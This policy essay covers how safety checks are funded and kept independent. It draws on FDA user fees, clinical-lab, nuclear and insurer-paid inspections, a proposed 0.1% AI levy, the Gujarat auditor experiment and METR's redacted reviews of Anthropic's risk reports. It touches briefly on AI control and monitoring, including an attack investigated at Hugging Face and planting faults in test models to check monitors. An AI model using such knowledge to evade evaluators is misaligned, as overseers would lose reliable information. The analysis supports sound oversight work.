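The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 26.9 months in 1993 to 12.0 in 1998, and for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance in treatment, from 20.5 months to 6.4. The FDA attributes the drop to the reviewers it hired with the fees. That is plausible, since the original problem was a shortage of reviewers and approvals sped up after the hiring. But there was no similar agency without fees for comparison, and AIDS patients' groups were also pressing the FDA to move faster.

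The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the fees with bringing first approvals to the United States, as well as with speed. About 70% of new medicines now win approval there first, whereas 70% used to win it first abroad, and the Chamber calls the change a "direct result" of the programme. This is a business lobby's case for renewal, and changes in where companies develop and launch drugs could explain part of the shift. By the Chamber's own figures, current median times are 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, no faster than in 1998. Since then, the extra money has paid for a larger workload and a wider range of tasks.

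The first law let the FDA spend fees only on the review itself, and Congress took 15 years to extend them to the whole life of a drug:

| Year of law | Work that fees could pay for |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Review, from application to decision |
| 1997 | Also advice to companies during human trials |
| 2002 | Also earlier development, and safety monitoring for up to three years after approval |
| 2007 | Safety monitoring for as long as the drug is on sale |

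Fees could pay for monitoring only drugs approved after 1 October 2002, and for no more than three years. They could never have paid for monitoring the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The 2007 law removed both limits and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. But in fiscal 2008, fees still paid for 58% of the FDA's drug work before approval and only 25% of its work afterwards. The Congressional Research Service also describes pressure on the budget for work that fees didn't cover, such as reviewing generic drugs, because the agency had to maintain its own spending on new-drug review to keep the fees.

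The imbalance arose because a company that paid $100,000 in 1993 could avoid delays costing $10 million a month, while monitoring after approval could only reveal problems with its product. AI developers would have a similar reason to support fees for quick testing before release and to resist fees for finding failures later. The first version of an AI levy should therefore explicitly fund monitoring after release.

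Funding safety work doesn't necessarily mean that problems are found sooner. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes an analysis of 560 drugs approved over nearly two decades. It found that the 2007 law, which funded safety work and gave the FDA stronger powers, made no significant difference overall to the time before a drug's first safety action, though some actions came earlier. The result is hard to interpret because better monitoring finds problems sooner, but there are fewer to find if review before approval also improves.

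### Approvals just before the deadline

The fees came with targets for how quickly the FDA decides on applications, currently 90% of standard ones within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and their odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high.

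The first figure is very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn, with a confidence interval of 2.6% to 36%.

FDA staff disputed the findings in the same journal. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*, no law requires the agency to meet the deadlines. But the FDA risked losing future fees if it missed too many.

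*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data. It first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline began, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. The chance then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Approvals showed no such peak before the fees were introduced.

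Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs approved under the fee system. Those approved within two months of a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new serious warning. They suggest that reviewers ran out of time for the last stage, when reviewers settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks.

Another explanation is that easy cases finish early and doubtful drugs take until the deadline, so the late approvals would be riskier whether or not anyone hurried. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing them with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before deadlines existed. They reported similar results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in the data and said that the analysis had left out obvious explanations. They were FDA economists with an interest in the answer,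 though that doesn't make their corrections wrong. After correcting for both problems, they found no robust or significant link with safety.

There is strong evidence that deadlines cause drug approvals to bunch, but the evidence that this harmed patients is disputed. Ending the fee deadlines wouldn't end the bunching. Cato Institute (2021) summarises research on approvals that cluster at the ends of months and years, in response to informal deadlines that no particular policy created. It suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or sending some drugs from busy periods to a "holding tank" for a second review. An AI evaluator with a target for test times could similarly retest a random sample of the models it cleared in the last few days before a deadline.

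### Clinical laboratories and nuclear plants

Drug fees mostly pay for one large decision per product. The fees on US clinical laboratories, which test patients' blood and tissue, are a closer model for AI monitoring because they pay for recurring inspections, usually every two years.

A 1988 law on clinical laboratories set up two kinds of fee. Every laboratory pays a certificate fee, which covers the general cost of running the programme, and laboratories without private accreditation also pay for their inspections (InsuranceNewsNet, *Medicare Program; Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Fees*). Laboratories that need more of the inspectors' time therefore pay more.

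The weakness of these fees was that inflation eroded their value. MLO's *CLIA Updates* reports that they would no longer have covered the programme's costs by the end of fiscal 2023. A rule from CMS (2023) raised them by 18% to keep the funding sustainable. The increase was worth about $12.1 million a year, which implies that the existing fees raised roughly $67 million. According to CDC, the US public health agency, the rule also lets officials adjust fees for inflation every two years and charges laboratories for an inspection after a complaint only if inspectors confirm the complaint. At 3% inflation, a fee that is not adjusted loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so a safety programme that depends on it can shrink by that much without a vote to cut it.

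The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. In recent years, an operating power reactor has paid a little over $5 million a year, plus hourly charges for inspections and licensing work. The fees help pay for inspectors who work full-time at the plant.

Only about 94 reactors cover the shared costs through an annual fee. If ten closed and those costs stayed the same, the fee for the rest would rise by 12%. Congress has therefore capped the fee for operating reactors. An AI levy that relied on five or six leading developers would be even more vulnerable if one of them failed or left.

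If an accident at a nuclear plant causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every nuclear operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. This gives operators a financial reason to care how well their competitors run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's ratings into account.

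### Inspection paid for by insurers

An insurer has a reason to pay for inspections when it expects them to save more in claims than they cost. The usual example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* and well over a thousand people died. The company sold insurance together with regular inspections and could refuse to cover a boiler its engineers thought unsafe.

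Several changes besides insurance may have helped end the era of boiler explosions, though insurance often gets the credit. The company certainly inspected boilers on a large scale, but Massachusetts also passed strict boiler laws after a 1905 shoe factory explosion killed 58 people, and American engineers published a national construction code ten years later. Steel and boiler design also improved. Owners who bought insurance were probably more careful to begin with, so a lower accident rate among insured boilers wouldn't measure the effect of inspection.

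The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers have funded since 1959, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Suppose its tests cost $30 million a year and reduce claims by $200 million across the industry. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $20 million, so it would lose money by funding the tests alone, but insurers together would gain $170 million.

There is good evidence that car makers respond to new tests. In 2012 the institute began crashing the front corner of cars into a barrier. The first 11 models tested were all luxury or near-luxury cars, yet 8 got one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers strengthened later models, and most eventually passed. The institute has also found that drivers of cars with a good rating in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating. That figure is not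 independent, because the institute runs the tests. Its researchers allowed for differences such as drivers' age, but careful drivers may still choose better-rated cars, which could explain part of the difference.

Anaesthetists' insurance premiums fell considerably in real terms between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. The fall is usually attributed to better monitoring, which is said to have cut deaths from anaesthesia from about 1 in 10,000 operations to 1 in 200,000 or fewer. Those death rates are hard to compare because they come from studies that covered different patients and defined an anaesthetic death differently. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse reviewed the evidence and put the rate at his own hospitals at about 1 in 13,000.

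Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced standards for monitoring patients under anaesthetic in 1985. The hospitals owned their insurer, so they kept the savings from fewer claims. John Eichhorn counted 11 serious anaesthetic accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients there from 1976 to 1988, only one of them after the standards began. The drop is encouraging, but with so few accidents it could be chance. A Danish trial with 20,802 patients later tested the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff with oximeters noticed low oxygen 19 times as often as staff without them, but the two groups of patients had about as many complications. The trial was too small to rule out an effect on deaths.

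Insurers' claims records helped doctors see what was going wrong, and some insurers rewarded better monitoring with lower premiums. No one knows how much of the improvement came from the insurers rather than from new equipment, better drugs or the profession's own standards.

These cases suggest that insurers' inspections work well under three conditions. Insurers need to be able to measure losses so they can tell whether inspections save money. They also need to cover many similar risks, so they can learn about one boiler or car from claims on others. Finally, inspectors need a penalty that matters to the owner, usually the power to refuse cover or raise its price. The crash-test institute can't do either, but its ratings can reduce a car maker's sales.

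### Public and voluntary money for AI checks

Nobody yet collects a comparable fee from AI developers to pay for safety testing on a national scale. General taxation pays for most public testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, the largest government body of its kind, had an annual budget of about £66 million as of 2025. For its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. The UK institute's annual budget is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

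Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, and $454 million in British public commitments in 2024. These totals cover AI of every kind, including systems that governments buy for their own use, so they are not safety budgets.

Tax funding doesn't depend on developers' revenue, so it can continue through a bad year for the industry, but it is exposed to political change. In June 2025, less than two years after announcing its AI safety institute, the US government dropped "safety" from the institute's name and changed its priorities.

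Voluntary funds have been smaller. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropists in a safety research fund of just over $10 million. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That July the UK AI Security Institute announced a £15 million alignment research fund supported by companies and charities. These funds can pay for work that no government has approved yet, but donors can stop giving at any time, and research grants don't cover monitoring that has to run every day.

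### What a levy of 0.1% would pay for

A levy could provide steadier funding. A charge of 0.1% on $50 billion of AI revenue would raise $50 million a year. This is a cautious base, since Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. An evaluator might spend the money like this:

| Use | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| 100 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads | $25 million |
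| Computing and outside tests | $12 million |
| Monitoring and investigating failures after release | $8 million |
| Reserve | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$50 million** |

Two years of payments into the reserve would cover about ten weeks of spending, the minimum reserve the FDA aims for. By the earlier estimates, an automated behaviour audit with expert review costs about $158,000, so auditing 50 releases a year would use $7.9 million of the testing budget. But the levy couldn't replace developers' own checks. Using human review to show that the invented assistant fails no more than once a day would cost $120 million, more than twice what the levy raises.

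The burden on each developer would be small. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million, and the assistant's cost per request would rise by a thousandth of a cent. A company with $5 billion in revenue that funded the same evaluator alone would spend 1% of its revenue, while its competitors would pay nothing.

The details would matter more than the rate:

- **Fixed rate or target.** If revenue doubled, a fixed rate would raise $100 million whether or not the evaluator needed it. Under the FDA's method, officials would set the budget first, and the rate would fall to 0.05%.
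- **Charge for each release.** If a fifth of the money came from release fees, as with drug applications, each of the 50 releases would cost $200,000. That could lead developers to describe a new model as a minor update.
- **What to count.** A charge on revenue misses models that developers give away and agents they use only internally. A charge on computing would cover both if auditors could trust the logs.

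Revenue is a better base for a levy on AI developers than profit, because developers can run at a loss for years. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Platforms that made no profit therefore paid nothing, however much supervision they needed. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court left the decisions in effect temporarily.

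Some proposals would charge AI companies for other purposes. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that about 3% of AI revenue could go to the government for redistribution. On revenue of $50 billion that would be $1.5 billion, thirty times the levy in this example, but none of it would necessarily pay for safety checks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, comes closer to funding supervision. It provides for an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it regulates.

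### AI insurance

Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Before then, several large insurers had asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. An exclusion may make a wealthy company more careful, but it removes a source of compensation for the victims of a company that can't pay for the harm itself.

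Others have started to sell cover specifically for AI failures. Armilla, which offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, publishes a standard that requires an independent audit and new technical tests at least every quarter. This resembles the boiler insurer's method, but the market is too new to tell whether insured agents cause fewer losses.

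Like a developer, an insurer counts only its own share of a loss. Suppose an audit costs $5,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million failure from 2% to 1%. The audit saves society $10,000 on average. If the policy pays at most $300,000, the audit saves the insurer only $3,000, so the insurer won't pay for it. The insurer may still require the customer to pay for the audit, and the customer will agree if its own share of the remaining loss is large enough.

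Thousands of businesses can use the same AI model, so one fault can cause losses at many of them at once, whereas boilers in different factories rarely explode on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay between about $400,000 and $1.7 million a year. If all 1,000 businesses depend on one model and fail together, the insurer still pays $1 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Covering more users of the same model would increase that $100 million payout without spreading the risk.

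The three conditions therefore hold better for some AI risks than for others:

| Insured risk | Measurable losses | Many similar risks | Power to refuse cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| AI tools in small businesses | Partly, as claims build up | Yes, but many may fail together | Strong if customers or lenders demand insurance |
| Leading AI developers | Only for ordinary failures | No, there are too few | Weak, because they can go without |

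The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of a $1 billion loss. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had more than $100 billion in cash, and a developer with that much money can do without an insurer that asks for too many checks. An insurer's refusal to cover developers of that size would be a serious threat only if the law required them to have insurance, as it does for nuclear plants.

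## Keeping paid checkers independent

A levy or an insurance premium can pay an evaluator, but the money buys little information if the company under review chooses the evaluator and can drop it. The evaluator then risks losing its next contract whenever it reports bad news, so its reports may offer only reassurance, both to the company and to the customers and regulators who rely on them.

### What a pass is worth

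Suppose one AI model in five has a serious fault, and an evaluator can find 80% of such faults. If the evaluator reports everything it finds, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being faulty. If it charges the same fee and issues the same certificate but reports only a quarter of the faults it finds, the chance is about 17%, hardly better than the 20% before testing.

An evaluator that cares only about money will hide a fault if:

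chance that a bad report loses the client × value of the client's future business > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose a client's future business is worth $250,000 to an evaluator, and an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing it. The evaluator's expected loss from reporting a problem is then $125,000. If an evaluator who hides the problem has a 2% chance of being caught and would then lose $400,000 of other work, the expected loss from hiding it is $8,000. Rechecking a fifth of the evaluator's reports would raise that to about $80,000, which is still too little to make honest reporting the better choice. But if somebody else assigns evaluators to clients, an unfavorable report no longer loses any business, so the evaluator gains nothing by hiding the problem unless the client offers a bribe.

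Although most evaluators care about more than money, competition can drive out the strict ones, because a company that wants an easy pass will hire a more lenient evaluator.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court ruled in 1996 that factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the required readings.

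Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
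- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The old system produced a lot of false data. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

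| | According to auditors | According to repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

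Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the change.

Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

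Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

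Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but their estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

### What the experiment tested together

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, though two results are suggestive. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, and there was no similar rise under the old rules. But the bonuses began at the same time for everyone in the new scheme, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, which suggests that the rechecks mattered.

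Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even if their work were rechecked. And even with random assignment, the old price wouldn't have covered the laboratory work. This reasoning is convincing, so a funder who copies only the central pool shouldn't expect the 80% reduction.

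The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and the colleges that rechecked them might have started to collude.

### Inspections chosen at random

California's workplace safety inspectors work for the state, so employers neither choose nor pay them. The effects of such inspections are normally hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where something has already gone wrong. Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

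California also chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or put employers out of business.

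These results show that checks by an independent inspector can reduce harm, but the study didn't compare independent inspectors with inspectors the employer pays. The state also inspected openly and could impose fines, so the study can't separate the effect of what inspectors found from the effect of employers' fear of the next visit.

But more inspection doesn't always help. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report on the Gujarat project, Duflo and colleagues describe a second experiment that raised government inspections from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. Officials cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis, pollution from the plants didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

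### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the developers it assesses (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers do give METR model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

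METR also doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its fundraising page on Every.org. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has described a looser rule that allowed employees other than senior decision-makers to give as long as their donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has presumably tightened the policy since then. Barnes also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

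Access is the harder problem. METR could buy tokens if it had to, but nobody sells access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records. In the formula for hiding a fault, the evaluator's future access replaces the client's future business, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as it can end a contract.

This doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticising developers. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It published its original review alongside a version that accounted for Anthropic's expected corrections, so readers could see what had changed. A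 finding that stopped a major release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

### Who decides what the public can read

An honest evaluator is of limited use to outsiders if the developer can remove its findings. METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably during the autumn of 2026:

| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Also internal data and staff |
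| What Anthropic could do | Redact any part, or veto publication | Redact information that wasn't public |
| What METR could disclose | That Anthropic had made no redactions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether it mattered |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a developer's veto over publication makes a series of reviews hard to judge. If a developer vetoed every bad review, the public would see only good ones, each with a truthful statement that nothing had been redacted.

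The November terms removed this problem, but the public still couldn't see much of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for 11 weeks and held about fifteen interviews. At $250,000 per person a year, that would cost METR's donors about $130,000. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

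Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the same reason could also be used to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether it was. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full text and report whether each redaction was justified.

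Even with the redactions, the access revealed information that Anthropic's public report lacked. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report in August said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

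*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones. Cotra works at METR and admits that its own report on the Hugging Face attack left out its prompts and code. She also thinks the science is too young for audits in the usual sense, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

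### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

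Accenture will be a test of that rule, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services to businesses. Whether this makes Accenture dependent on Anthropic is a matter of degree, but the evaluators should at least have no stake in those sales.

Evaluators who work among a company's staff can notice things that don't appear in any report, but they may also come to share the staff's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported much more honestly once their pay and next job no longer depended on the plants they audited. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to decide whether embedded evaluators stay.

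Anthropic currently makes that decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes that future legislation include embedded evaluators along with testing and auditing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls, work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and have their boards oversee safety. The accord sets no spending level for safety, so it doesn't distinguish a company that funds a small yearly review from one that pays for a permanent team.

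### Whether evaluators should need a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the one that would override some state laws.

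A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators and gives the others something to lose, but it is worth much more when somebody rechecks their reports. Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, and many of them still reported false readings. Suppose an evaluator in the earlier example would also lose its licence if caught hiding a fault. That raises the cost of being caught from $400,000 to $2 million. With a 2% chance of being caught, the expected cost is still only $40,000, less than the $125,000 it gains by keeping the client happy. If somebody rechecks a fifth of its reports, the expected cost rises to $400,000.

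Strict licensing requirements could further reduce the small number of organisations that can evaluate the most advanced models. The licensing body could also refuse a licence to exclude an awkward critic, so it should publish its reasons for any refusal and give applicants a right of appeal.

### Pressure on a company's own checkers

Outside evaluators learn a lot from a developer's staff, who may know which records to ask for. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, an evaluator with excellent formal access may still learn little.

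On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

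The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts don't settle who is right, and each could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Either way, other employees may become more cautious.

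Developers could reduce that risk by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and having someone outside the management chain settle disputes before anyone is fired. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate, but outside evaluators don't belong to either group.

### Five questions about any arrangement

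| Question | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's new rules | METR's November work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who may redact? | Nobody, but plants could shop for a lenient auditor | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Who rechecks? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | Nobody has announced a recheck |
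| What follows a bad report? | A possible penalty, but the regulator distrusted the reports | A possible penalty, based on better reports | Publicity, and whatever Anthropic decides |

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme could pay evaluators from a levy, but it would need some changes. METR spent 11 weeks on one assessment, so assigning a new evaluator to each release would waste much of what the previous one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

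Rechecks would be affordable. At the earlier estimate of $158,000 for a behaviour audit with expert review, repeating ten of 50 audits a year would cost about $1.6 million. Paying for accuracy would be harder, because AI evaluations often have no equivalent of taking a second sample from the same chimney to check the first. The fund could plant faults in some test models, as a customer can do to test a monitor, and base evaluators' pay on how well they detect the faults.

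The consequences of an unfavorable report should also be set in advance, so that the developer can't choose them afterwards. A law or a large customer's contract could state which findings delay a release, how long the developer has to fix the problems, and which outside body confirms the fixes.
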